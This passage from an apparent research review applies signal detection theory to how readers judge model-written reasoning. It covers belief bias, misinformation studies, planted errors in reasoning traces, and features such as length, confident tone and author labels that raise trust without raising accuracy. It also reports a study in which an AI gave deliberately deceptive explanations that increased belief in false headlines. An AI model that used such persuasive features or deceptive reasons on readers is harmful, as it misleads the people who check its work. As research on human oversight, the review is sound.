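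Supporters of an older model objected that Dube and colleagues' analysis fitted the evidence no better than their own model did, and that belief bias is more than a response bias. Trippas and colleagues then found that believability affected how well people told good arguments from bad when the arguments were complex, but not when they were simple. The effect disappeared when people had to hurry, and in people with low cognitive capacity. This fits the idea that an unbelievable conclusion prompts some people to reason more carefully if they have the time and ability. It also suggests that hurried raters who like a model's answer become more willing to trust its reasoning, but not worse at telling good reasoning from bad.

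Other evidence favours response bias as the main explanation. In the first two experiments of *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (2014), participants saw two arguments together and had to pick the valid one, and belief bias did not appear. A general readiness to say "valid" doesn't help in that task, because participants have to choose exactly one argument. Pooled confidence ratings from 22 experiments with 993 people also showed no overall effect of believability on how well people told valid arguments from invalid ones. In one of the larger experiments, though, people who did better on a short test of reflective thinking were better at telling them apart when the conclusions were unbelievable.

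A believable conclusion might lower the threshold, or it might make every argument seem stronger, valid and invalid alike. Sliding both bell curves to the right gives the same percentages as sliding the threshold to the left, so c cannot distinguish the two. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019), in *Belief bias is response bias*, tried to separate them by showing believable arguments to one group of people and unbelievable ones to another. They expected c to differ between the groups if believability changes the threshold, but not if it changes the apparent strength of the arguments. It did differ, which favours the threshold explanation. The same question is open for polished reasoning traces, which may look better to readers or may lead them to demand less.

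### True and false headlines

Judging whether a headline is true resembles judging whether a solution is sound. Gawronski, Ng and Luke (2023) ran four experiments with 2,423 people for *Truth Sensitivity and Partisan Bias in Responses to Misinformation*. In the first, 373 American Democrats and Republicans read 60 headlines. Half the headlines were true and half were false, and within each half, equal numbers favoured Democrats and Republicans. Some participants judged whether each headline was true, and the others said whether they would consider sharing it online.

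In *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, Gawronski, Nahon and Ng report that people who judged whether headlines were true had a much higher d′ than people who decided whether to share them. The sharers also had a higher threshold, so they said yes less often, but their discrimination was not significantly different from chance. Someone who had asked only about sharing might have concluded that people can't tell true headlines from false ones. Raters of model-written reasoning could likewise discriminate better when asked "Is this reasoning sound?" than when asked "Would you use this answer?"

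Both groups also had a lower threshold for headlines that suited their party. Across the four experiments, this partisan bias was unrelated to how well people told true from false, and it predicted acceptance of false headlines more strongly than that ability did. *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes a reader's overall threshold from "myside bias", the difference in threshold between claims that suit the reader's views and claims that don't.

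For *Biased Judgment or Lack of Skill?* (2026), Gehle, Schemer and colleagues asked 19,037 people in 19 countries in 2022 to rate ten statements about the war in Ukraine, from "very certain it's false" to "very certain it's true". They measured discrimination by the chance that a person rates a random true statement above a random false one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement. It averaged 0.660 for statements favourable to Russia and 0.659 for statements unfavourable to it. But c, the threshold for believing a statement, averaged 0.66 for the favourable statements and 0.04 for the others. People told true from false about equally well for both kinds of statement, but needed much more convincing to believe the pro-Russian ones. A rater could also have one threshold for a model's moral verdicts and another for its arithmetic.

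In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2026) measured 15 personal traits in two studies. People who scored higher on cognitive reflection and open-minded thinking were better at telling true information from false, but none of the traits was robustly associated with myside bias or with how readily people judged information to be true. If this carries over to reasoning traces, a screening test could find raters who notice more mistakes, but it wouldn't reveal which of them are quick to trust.

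Training raters to spot bad reasoning could simply make them more sceptical, a problem also debated in research on "inoculation" against misinformation. Inoculation games and videos teach people the techniques of manipulative news, and people who have played the games believe fewer false headlines. A 2023 reanalysis attributed this to players becoming more sceptical of all headlines, including true ones. In *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and concluded that games and videos improve discrimination without making people uniformly more sceptical. The size of this dataset makes the earlier reading harder to maintain. Experiments that showed people only false news could not have tested either claim. Because a rater who rejects everything will catch every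 mistake, a course that teaches raters to spot bad reasoning also needs to test them on sound solutions.

### When d′ misleads

The formulas assume that the two bell curves are equally wide. If impressions of sound solutions vary more than impressions of wrong ones, d′ comes out too low for lenient readers and too high for strict ones. The experiment with abstract arguments may be an example. Its acceptance rates give a d′ of 0.37 for the group that expected mostly valid arguments and 0.62 for the group that expected few. The second group may have discriminated better, but the two groups could also have discriminated equally well if impressions of valid arguments varied about 1.4 times as much as impressions of invalid ones.

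Confidence ratings can test the assumption of equal widths, because each point on the scale acts as a separate threshold. A researcher can count only "very sure it's sound" as trust, then add "fairly sure", and so on, and plot H against F each time. The points form a curve called a receiver operating characteristic, or ROC, whose shape shows whether the widths are equal. Two pairs of percentages aren't enough for this test, because some ratio of widths will usually fit any two. In the pooled belief-bias data, the widths were about equal once the analysis allowed for differences between people and between arguments. They may not be equal for reasoning traces, so a researcher who collects ratings on a scale should plot the curve before relying on d′.

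Pooling readers causes a different error, which is to understate how well they tell sound solutions from wrong ones. If we merge equal numbers of the trusting and wary readers from the invented example, the combined group trusts 75% of sound solutions and 50.5% of wrong ones. Its d′ is 0.66, lower than that of either group. Pooling also lowered discrimination in Gehle and colleagues' figures. It was about 0.66 for each kind of statement but 0.615 for all statements together, because people applied such different thresholds to the two kinds. Researchers can avoid this error by calculating the scores separately, or by using a statistical model that gives each reader and each solution its own values, but they need several judgements from each reader. Park and colleagues' workers saw only one trace each, so a d′ can't be calculated for any individual worker.

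Several judgements may still be too few. If a reader with the trusting group's percentages judges 15 sound and 15 wrong solutions, the standard error of d′ is about 0.56. An estimate of 0.75 would then be compatible with anything from no discrimination to a d′ above 1.8. It is also impossible to calculate d′ directly for a reader who trusts all or none of the solutions of one kind, because z of 100% or 0% is infinite. Gawronski, Ng and Luke used a standard correction, which replaces 0 with 1/(2N) and 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of items of that kind. With this correction, a reader who makes no mistakes gets a d′ of 3.67 on 15 items of each kind but 2.56 on five. High scores from tests of different lengths are therefore not comparable.

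Finally, d′ depends on both the readers and the material. *Debunking Three Myths About Misinformation* argues that people are quite good at telling true information from false, while the score of 0.66 for statements about Ukraine, equivalent to a d′ of about 0.6, is modest. Both may be right, since some falsehoods are much easier to recognise than others. An average can also hide the errors that matter most. Suppose half of the wrong solutions contain glaring mistakes and are always rejected, while the other half contain mistakes that readers never notice. If readers trust 90% of the sound solutions, they also trust 90% of those with hidden mistakes, which is 45% of all the wrong solutions. Their overall d′ is 1.4, nearly twice that of the invented groups, but their d′ for the hidden mistakes is zero.

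## How often do readers notice mistakes in model-written reasoning?

In recent experiments, readers noticed between 40% and 90% of the mistakes that researchers had planted in model-written reasoning. An average would mean little because the tasks ranged from checking primary-school arithmetic to looking for gaps in a moral argument.

### Contradictions, inventions and missing steps

For their study of moral verdicts, Park and colleagues started with error-free traces. They left some unchanged and planted one error in each of the others. For an omission, they removed a sentence that the verdict depended on and smoothed over the gap. For a contradiction, they rewrote a sentence to conflict with the rest of the trace. For an invention, they added a plausible detail that was in neither the picture of the scene nor its written description. Two annotators checked 120 of the edited traces and confirmed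 the intended error in 95.8% of them.

The 800 online workers had no stated time limit, and the median worker took 6.8 minutes to read one trace and answer the questions about it.

| Trace | Readers who flagged an error | d′ | Mean agreement with verdict (1–7) | Mean trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | – | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 0.75 | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 | 3.52 | 2.33 |
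| Invention | 66.3% | 1.44 | 3.38 | 2.22 |

To calculate d′, we can count every unflagged trace as accepted. Readers accepted 84.5% of clean traces and 60.6% of traces with an omission, so d′ = z(84.5%) − z(60.6%) = 1.02 − 0.27 = 0.75. They accepted only 31.0% of traces with a contradiction, so d′ for contradictions is 1.51. If the assumptions of signal detection theory hold, a reader who saw a clean trace beside a contradictory one would pick the clean one 86% of the time.

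Park and colleagues think omissions are harder to notice because readers can find a contradiction or an invention on the page but have to think of a missing step themselves. This probably explains much of the gap, but some readers may have noticed an omission and not minded. A missing premise isn't obviously the "factual or logical error" that readers were asked about, and people often leave out steps they consider obvious. Even research mathematicians disagreed about how much a proof may leave out.

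People also miss important omissions. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, asked ten marketing and sales professionals to read plain-language descriptions of a model's eight analyses of a television company's sales data and list the shortcomings of each. The participants flagged explicit errors more often than missing elements. Most didn't notice that an explanation of sudden peaks in sales ignored seasonal effects such as holidays, though noticing this takes marketing knowledge rather than technical skill. When the model's task was to add variables that would help predict sales, no participant named the ones it should have added. Every analysis had at least one flaw, so the study provides no false rejection rate or d′.

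AI models had the same weakness. Park and colleagues gave their task to six vision-language models, which take in pictures as well as text. Depending on the model, the models flagged 30–68% of omissions, 70–94% of contradictions and 50–88% of inventions. Asking again didn't help much. In a repeat with 50 traces of each kind, one model tried each trace five times. It identified the contradictions every time but missed 58% of the omissions on all five attempts.

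Omissions were also the most common error in the six models' unedited traces, according to GPT-5.2, one of the six, which classified the errors. A study that plants equal numbers of each type of error may therefore overestimate how well readers notice mistakes in ordinary traces.

### Trust and the verdict

Planted errors lowered the mean trust rating from 3.23 for clean traces to 2.22 for traces with an invention. If each kind of trace had about 200 readers, the published confidence intervals imply that this drop was about 0.65 standard deviations. Asking readers directly about errors gave a d′ of 1.44, which means it separated the two kinds of trace roughly twice as well as asking about trust.

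The drop in trust for flawed traces came mostly from readers who flagged an error. Their mean trust rating was 1.99. Readers of flawed traces who didn't flag an error gave a mean rating of 3.12, close to the rating for clean traces.

Trust was more strongly related to agreement with the verdict (a correlation of 0.82) than to flagging an error (−0.45). A correlation of 1 or −1 means a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means none. Part of the difference comes from how the responses were collected. Trust and agreement were both seven-point ratings given one after the other, while flagging an error was a yes-or-no answer, which can't follow a seven-point scale as closely.

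Did noticing an error matter to trust at all, apart from its connection with agreement? Agreement and flagging had a correlation of −0.29, which is enough to calculate a partial correlation, an estimate of how trust and flagging go together among readers who agree with the verdict equally:

(−0.45 + 0.82 × 0.29) / √[(1 − 0.82²)(1 − 0.29²)] ≈ −0.39

So readers who flagged an error were less trusting even when they liked the verdict just as much.

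Park and colleagues also controlled the verdicts, which gives better evidence than the correlations. Half of the traces ended in the verdict the scene's original annotators gave, and half in the opposite one. The table labels these verdicts "right" and "wrong", although they are based on the annotators' moral opinions.

| Trace | Right verdict: flagged | Right verdict: trust | Wrong verdict: flagged | Wrong verdict: trust |
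|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 4.45 | 27% | 1.97 |
| Omission | 31% | 3.72 | 48% | 1.98 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 3.10 | 82% | 1.55 |
| Invention | 51% | 3.02 | 78% | 1.43 |

Changing a clean trace's verdict from right to wrong lowered trust by 2.48 points, while adding an invented detail to a trace with the right verdict lowered it by 1.43. Readers therefore trusted traces with an invented detail and the right verdict more than clean traces with the wrong verdict, so ranking the two sets by trust alone would put the less sound reasoning first.

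Readers also reported errors in 27% of the clean traces with a wrong verdict, compared with 4% of those with a right one. They may have assumed that a verdict they disagreed with must rest on an error. They may also have been right, because reasoning that reaches a wrong verdict presumably goes wrong somewhere, even if it has no omission, contradiction or invention. The overall false rejection rate of 15.5% mixes these two groups. For the traces with right verdicts alone, d′ rises to about 1.3 for omissions and 1.9 for contradictions. These figures are rough, since 4% of about 100 readers is only four people.

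### The format readers prefer

If readers know which kind of text helps them find mistakes, a researcher could ask them. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested whether they do with 50 people recruited from university classes. GPT-5 solved arithmetic problems, factual questions and logic puzzles in six formats. One was the plain text a model produces when told to think step by step. In another, Plan-and-Solve, the model writes a plan and then carries it out.

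The researchers planted a wrong calculation or a false premise in some traces. In the error-finding task, each participant saw one problem in all six formats, some with errors and some without, and either picked the faulty step or answered "no error" or "I cannot determine". At the end, participants chose the format they found most helpful for evaluating AI-generated outputs.

| | Plain step-by-step text | Plan-and-Solve |
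|---|---|---|
| Chosen as most helpful | 11 of 50 (22%) | 13 of 50 (26%) |
| Flawed traces noticed | 22 of 24 (91.7%) | 23 of 24 (95.8%) |
| Faulty step located, when the reader picked a step | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 12 of 21 (57.1%) |
| Clean traces flagged or left undetermined | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) |
| d′ | 2.8 | 2.6 |

Plan-and-Solve was the most popular format, but its readers located far fewer of the errors and rejected more of the error-free traces. Lim and colleagues conclude that readers' preferences don't match their performance.

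This result rests on small differences in counts. Plan-and-Solve won by two votes. The difference in false rejections comes from three judgements, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about four times in ten. Readers noticed that something was wrong about equally often in both formats, so d′ is nearly the same.

The difference in locating errors is harder to attribute to chance. If all the judgements were independent, chance would produce a gap this large about 4 times in 1,000. But they were not independent, because the flawed traces in each of these two formats came from only six problems, with about four readers each. Three awkward traces could account for all nine failures. The format may also have contributed, since a mistake in a plan can reappear when the model carries the plan out, and the reader then has to guess which step counts as the error.

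Participants judged the formats better when the question was narrower. Plain text got the most votes, 16, as the format that made incorrect steps easiest to detect. When asked which format made it easiest to identify where the reasoning went wrong, 13 participants chose Least-to-Most, which splits a problem into smaller questions, and 10 chose plain text. Readers had located the most errors in these two formats, 95.5% in plain text and 90.5% in Least-to-Most. But Least-to-Most also had the highest rate of false rejection, 5 of 24, although this difference again comes from only a few judgements. Overall preference seems a poor guide to which formats help readers find errors, but the evidence doesn't show that people prefer the formats that help them least.

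Readers noticed more than 90% of the planted errors in every format, a much higher rate than in the moral traces. The problems were short, averaging about four steps. Unlike someone reading a single trace, participants could also compare versions of the same problem, and a calculation that differs from the previous version stands out.

### Answers that readers cannot check

People often consult a model because they can't work out the answer themselves. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tried to reproduce this situation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the Indian entrance examination for elite engineering colleges. They expected the participants to know enough to follow an explanation but not enough to solve most of the problems.

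Each participant saw eight problems with answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong. The participants were in five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other four groups also saw either R1's full reasoning trace, a short summary of the trace, an argument for the answer that another model had written afterwards, or arguments both for and against the answer.

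| What readers saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, readers who saw the full reasoning trace accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers than readers who saw only the answer, and practically the same share of the wrong ones. They also had the highest d′ of the five groups, which means they were the best at telling right answers from wrong ones. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", and that only seeing arguments both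 for and against an answer improved this ability. The traces were persuasive, in that they made readers more inclined to accept answers.

The one-sided argument fits the researchers' description better. It raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by 4 points, but d′ still increased.

The groups are too small to rank, because each percentage rests on only about 100 judgements. The gap between how often readers accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones was about 15 points wider with the full trace than with the answer alone, but the margin of error was about 19 points, so the trace may have made no difference. It is clearer that every group found the task hard. No group judged more than about 60% of the answers correctly, when guessing would have scored 50%, and readers with the full trace still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

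After each problem, participants also said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments but only 56.5% of the full traces. A different model had written the arguments, so they couldn't have been a record of how R1 reached its answers. Readers' impressions again didn't match their performance, since d′ was no higher with the arguments than with the traces.

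Readers accepted 87% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they didn't. We calculate from the published percentages that the answer was correct in about 55% of the cases where readers found the trace helpful and 44% of the cases where they didn't. Readers therefore acted as if finding a trace helpful were a much stronger sign of correctness than it was.

A trace may distract readers who can already check the answer and help those who can't. Participants who said they knew the solution immediately judged 80% of the answers correctly when they saw only the answer, and 64% when they saw a full trace. Those who said they couldn't solve the problem judged 47% correctly with the answer alone and 59% with a trace. However, these comparisons divide groups that were already small, and each group contained different people.

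### Subject and expertise

Readers who know a subject can still miss a model's mistakes in it. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, studied 86 Python programmers. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a program's result doesn't meet some condition. Some researchers have proposed that people review model-written assertions instead of whole programs, which are slow to check.

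One program in the study takes two lists and returns the elements they share, sorted and without repeats. A flawed assertion for it looks reasonable but wrongly fails when an element occurs twice in the first list. If the lists are [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the program correctly returns [1], but the assertion requires [1, 1]. To see the problem, a programmer has to think of a list with a repeated element, much as the readers of a false claim about prime factors had to think of the number 9.

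Each programmer judged ten assertions, half of them correct, in a 45- to 60-minute session. They were right about 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones, which gives a d′ of 0.62. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 in both cases, so it didn't help identify the mistakes they missed.

Explaining the assertions in plain English did not help overall. Programmers judged assertions less accurately when given poor explanations, which misstated what the assertion checked, than when given exact ones. Poor explanations also made them more confident than having no explanation (4.25 compared with 3.99). In a follow-up study, ten developers thought aloud as they worked, and they often compared the assertion piece by piece with the program's documentation. This method can miss an error in an assertion that mentions everything in the documentation.

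Readers do better with easier material. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 American undergraduates to check solutions to primary-school mathematics problems. The planted errors covered nine types, including wrong calculations, missing steps and confused units. Students who read ordinary text judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly and located 66.1% of the errors, while those with interactive versions did better. The students had no time limit, but those with ordinary text spent an average of only 65 seconds on each solution.

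The overall score of 73.5% is easy to misread because nine of every ten solutions were flawed. A student who answered "incorrect" every time would have scored 90%. If D is the share of flawed solutions that students rejected and A is the share of sound ones that they accepted, then 0.9D + 0.1A = 73.5%. Since A is between 0 and 100%, D is between 71% and 82%. We can therefore estimate fairly well from the overall score how often students noticed errors, but we can tell almost nothing about how often they rejected sound solutions.

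The other experiments included enough sound items to compare:

| Readers and material | Flawed items rejected | Sound items rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| University class participants, short problems in plain steps | 92% | 8% | 2.8 |
| Online workers, moral reasoning with a contradiction | 69% | 16% | 1.5 |
| Online workers, moral reasoning with an omission | 39% | 16% | 0.75 |
| Programmers, assertions about code | 49% | 26% | 0.6 |
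| High-school graduates, hard exam answers with full traces | 46% | 25% | 0.6 |

The programmers were the only professionals in this table, and they did about as well as school leavers facing physics problems they mostly couldn't solve. Expertise may still help, since none of these experiments gave the same items to experts and novices. In the study of proofs, the mathematicians rejected every clearly flawed proof, while undergraduates accepted half. Readers probably notice an error when checking it takes them little work, which would explain the programmers' results. An undergraduate can redo a primary-school calculation in a few seconds, but a programmer may need several minutes to find the one input that breaks an assertion.

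### Being asked to look for errors

In all of these experiments, readers were told to find errors or to judge whether something was correct. Many trust ratings require neither, so raters may well notice fewer mistakes. We don't know how many fewer, because none of the experiments compared readers who had such instructions with readers who didn't. But in the earlier work on proofs, telling people to check validity barely changed how they read.

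The study strongly encouraged the marketing professionals to look for mistakes. A highlighted note on every task warned them that the AI often makes mistakes and that some might be hard to notice. They had to restate the model's method in their own words, and the three best performers earned a bonus worth 75% of the base pay. Even so, all ten missed some flaws that could have led to bad decisions. In one task, they assessed a model's estimate of how much sales would rise if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200. Five of the ten noticed that the model had tested only $1,000.

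A more specific question may help more than a general warning. Park and colleagues tried three sets of instructions on a model that was checking the moral traces:

| Instructions | Omissions flagged | Clean traces flagged | d′ for omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for a factual or logical error | 31% | 20% | 0.35 |
| The same task, with definitions of the three error types | 79% | 20% | 1.65 |
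| Check in particular for a missing premise | 90% | 50% | 1.28 |

When the model was asked the same general question as the online workers, it was worse than they were at telling traces with omissions from clean ones. It did much better when given definitions of the error types. Telling it to look for missing premises made it flag a still larger share of omissions, but it then flagged half of the clean traces too, and d′ fell. A researcher who reported only the omissions caught would have chosen this last set of instructions. Park and colleagues did not test the definitions on human readers.

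## What makes reasoning look more trustworthy without making it more correct?

When readers miss a mistake, the reasoning's length, its tone or the name of its author can affect whether they trust it. To find such features, researchers give people similar questions, change one thing about how the answers look, and measure both how much people trust the answers and how well they do at the task or at telling right answers from wrong ones. A feature that raises trust without improving performance makes the reasoning more persuasive but no more useful.

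### Showing a trace, and making it longer

The simplest change is to show any reasoning at all. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results of 559 people who each answered ten problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, with a chatbot's help. One group saw only the chatbot's answers, another also saw a short summary of its reasoning, and a third saw a full reasoning trace. The models got five of the ten problems right, so anyone who copied every answer would have scored five.

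| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5 | GPT-5 | gpt-oss-20b |
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' estimate of their own score | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI (1–5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Interest and enjoyment (−3 to +3) | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1.32 |

Summaries raised trust by 0.22 points, or about 0.3 standard deviations, and made the chatbot more enjoyable to use, but they didn't raise scores. The margin of error on the difference in scores is about 0.3 of a problem, so the summaries are unlikely to have helped by more than a quarter of a problem out of ten. Both groups used the same model, which makes this the cleanest comparison in the experiment.

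People with full traces trusted the chatbot about as much as people with summaries did, but they solved about 0.7 fewer problems. The traces may not be the reason, because the groups also differed in other ways. GPT-5's full traces aren't available, so Fernandes and colleagues had to use a different model for this group. They also hid the final answer behind a button until the trace had finished, to make sure people saw the trace. The two models got the same number of problems right, but one model's mistakes may have been more tempting or its explanations less clear.

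All three groups overestimated their scores, by 1.7 problems with answers alone, 2.0 with summaries and 2.4 with full traces. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that a pleasant, fluent interaction makes people overrate their own performance. People who enjoyed the chatbot more did overestimate more, but full traces raised enjoyment without raising the average estimate. The full-trace group overestimated most only because it scored lowest.

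Making an explanation longer also raises people's confidence in the answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) asked 179 people how likely a model's answers were to be right. The model chose each answer, then wrote explanations of different lengths for it. The shortest version, about 9 words, stated only the answer and how sure the model was. Short explanations had a median of 24 to 34 words, depending on the model, and long ones 64 to 115.

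People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident in answers with long ones. But long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, the chance that a person rated the right one as more likely to be correct was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Guessing would give 0.5. Under the usual assumptions, the d′ values are about 0.14 and 0.25. The results were about four times as likely if length made no difference to how well people told right answers from wrong ones as if it did.

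Psychologists have found similar preferences in how people judge explanations unrelated to AI. According to *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, people prefer explanations that are longer, list more causes or include a label that adds no information about the phenomenon.

Readers seem to like longer reasoning only up to a point. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), 100 people rated reasoning about questions such as which of several events overlapped in time. Each person saw one kind of text. On a five-point scale, the median rating for being able to follow each step without confusion was 3.46 for DeepSeek R1's raw traces and 4.54 for summaries that another model was told to keep under 100 words. Steyvers and colleagues' long explanations were roughly as long as these summaries, so the two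 findings are compatible. Readers may prefer a full paragraph to either a bare answer or pages of a model's working.

People in Bhambri and colleagues' study gave their highest rating, 4.84, to traces that a simple program had built by picking out the relevant facts. The steps in these traces were verifiably correct, but the traces were also much simpler than R1's, so we can't tell from the ratings whether people were responding to soundness or to simplicity.

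### Sounding certain

Steyvers and colleagues also varied how certain the explanations sounded by having the model write that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of the same answer. For all three models in the study, each step up in certainty made people more confident that the answer was right. The wording was unrelated to whether the answer was right, because the researchers had assigned all three versions to every question.

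Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, compared the effect of such wording with that of an actual error. They gave 68 people six factual questions each, with a model's answer and its reasoning. Half of the reasoning contained a planted flaw. The reasoning ended with a sentence saying that the model was confident in it, a sentence saying that the model was hesitant, or neither. Some people saw the reasoning with the answer, some after a short delay, and some only when they clicked a button.

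| | Trust in the information (1–5) | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 4.09 | 94% |
| Flawed reasoning | 3.81 | 86% |
| Confident sentence | 4.14 | 96% |
| No sentence about certainty | 3.97 | 91% |
| Hesitant sentence | 3.75 | 84% |
| Reasoning shown with the answer | 3.92 | 89% |
| Reasoning shown after a delay | 3.91 | 95% |
| Reasoning shown on request | 4.03 | 88% |

Changing the closing sentence from hesitant to confident raised people's trust in the reasoning by 0.39 points. Correcting a flaw in the reasoning raised it by 0.28 points, so people weren't judging by tone alone, but tone had the larger effect. Park and colleagues similarly found that a confident tone made readers of moral reasoning less likely to notice errors.

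The people who accepted answers with flawed reasoning may not have been making a mistake. In Sun and colleagues' example, the question is whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The flawed reasoning puts Miami in California, then says it is on the Atlantic and correctly concludes that it is not on the West Coast. Someone who noticed the error could still sensibly accept the answer. If the other questions followed this pattern, the acceptance rates measure how much the flaw put people off, not how often it misled them.

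The timing of the reasoning had no significant effect, but the experiment could have missed an effect as large as that of the confident sentence. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 23 people, and the margin of error on a difference in trust between two groups was about 0.4 points. The comparisons of tone and correctness were more precise because every participant saw all six combinations.

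### Saying who wrote it

Some readers see an author's name or a label before they read the argument. In *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), 505 Americans each judged 32 comments on news stories, and half of the comments contained a logical fallacy. One comment argued that because the fear of snakes had saved many lives in Nepal, people should stick to the tradition. The researchers told different groups that the comments came from a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance or an AI with human assistance, and told a fifth group nothing about the source. All five groups judged comments from the same pool, which people had in fact written with AI assistance.

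| Stated author | Logical accuracy of comments with a fallacy (1–5) | Trust in the commenter (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| No label | 2.40 | 2.83 |

The comments without a fallacy got similar ratings under every label, averaging 3.84. So people who thought they were reading a human's words rated sound comments only about half a point above fallacious ones, while the gap was about 1.3 points in the other groups. The human label seems to have made people worse at telling good arguments from bad ones. If it had only made them more generous, it should have raised the ratings of sound comments too, which had room to rise.

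The AI label made hardly any difference compared with no label, so the gap came from extra leniency towards humans rather than extra suspicion of machines. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people read the supposedly human comments less carefully. Those groups did spend about three minutes less on the task, or six seconds less per comment. Readers may also have been more charitable to a human and filled in what they thought the person had meant.

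Readers of reasoning traces usually know that a model wrote them, so they are closer to the more critical groups in this experiment. The danger is greater when a company presents model-written analysis as the work of its staff "with AI assistance". Readers in the experiment found fallacies as sound under that label as under a purely human one.

### Giving reasons for a false claim

An explanation can also make a false claim more believable. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 Americans rated 20 news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, an AI system labelled the headline true or false, and the participant could revise the rating. About half of this feedback was deliberately wrong. Roughly half of the participants saw only the label, and the others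 also saw a reason for it written by the language model GPT-3.

Wrong verdicts alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points, and adding a false reason raised it by another 0.32. Wrong verdicts also made people doubt true headlines more when they came with a false reason. The verdict was the same with and without the reason, so the reason must have caused the extra change in belief.

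The paper also concludes that deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones, because they changed people's ratings more. This comparison is less convincing, because someone who already thinks a false headline is false can lower their rating of its truth only slightly when an honest explanation agrees, but can raise it a lot when a deceptive one disagrees. A fairer test would compare honest and deceptive explanations that contradict the reader's first opinion equally strongly.

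Some of the false reasons were also bad arguments. Danry and colleagues call an explanation logically valid if its being true would guarantee that the verdict is right. In one invalid explanation, the reasons for believing a headline about the broadcaster Newsmax planning to expand were that Newsmax supported Donald Trump and had hired his former campaign manager. Both reasons could be true without Newsmax planning to expand. Invalid explanations were less persuasive. Belief in false headlines was an estimated 0.35 points lower with them than with valid ones, but validity made no significant difference for true headlines.

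This suggests that people respond to the logic of an explanation, not just its presence. The evidence is thin, though, because the study used only 28 headlines with one deceptive explanation each. About half of the headlines were false, and the researchers kept the numbers of valid and invalid explanations roughly equal, so the result for false headlines probably compares about seven invalid explanations with seven valid ones. The analysis treats thousands of ratings of these few texts as independent, so it can't rule out that the invalid explanations happened to be weak in other ways.

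An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024), reports 1,192 participants because it includes a second group who judged trivia. One of its examples shows how a ground-truth error can spoil such a test. It lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true, and its deceptive explanation says the box is bright orange. Flight recorders are bright orange, so the scoring would count people as deceived when the explanation had moved them towards the truth.

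### Adding irrelevant science

A writer can make an explanation sound more expert with technical content that explains nothing. In a 2008 study, Weisberg and colleagues wrote good and bad explanations of psychological findings and added irrelevant neuroscience to some of them. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking another point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding. The added neuroscience was a claim that brain scans linked the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe.

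Irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to 81 novices and to 22 students on a neuroscience course, but not to 48 experts, according to the summary of results in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024). The experts found good explanations less satisfying when irrelevant neuroscience was added. A later meta-analysis of 60 experiments with about 13,800 people confirmed that irrelevant neuroscience raises laypeople's ratings, though only mildly.

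It is less clear whether the neuroscience makes people worse at telling good explanations from bad ones or just readier to approve of both. Väth and colleagues' two replications point in different directions. In the first, 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge, on a scale from −2 to 2, over several years of lectures:

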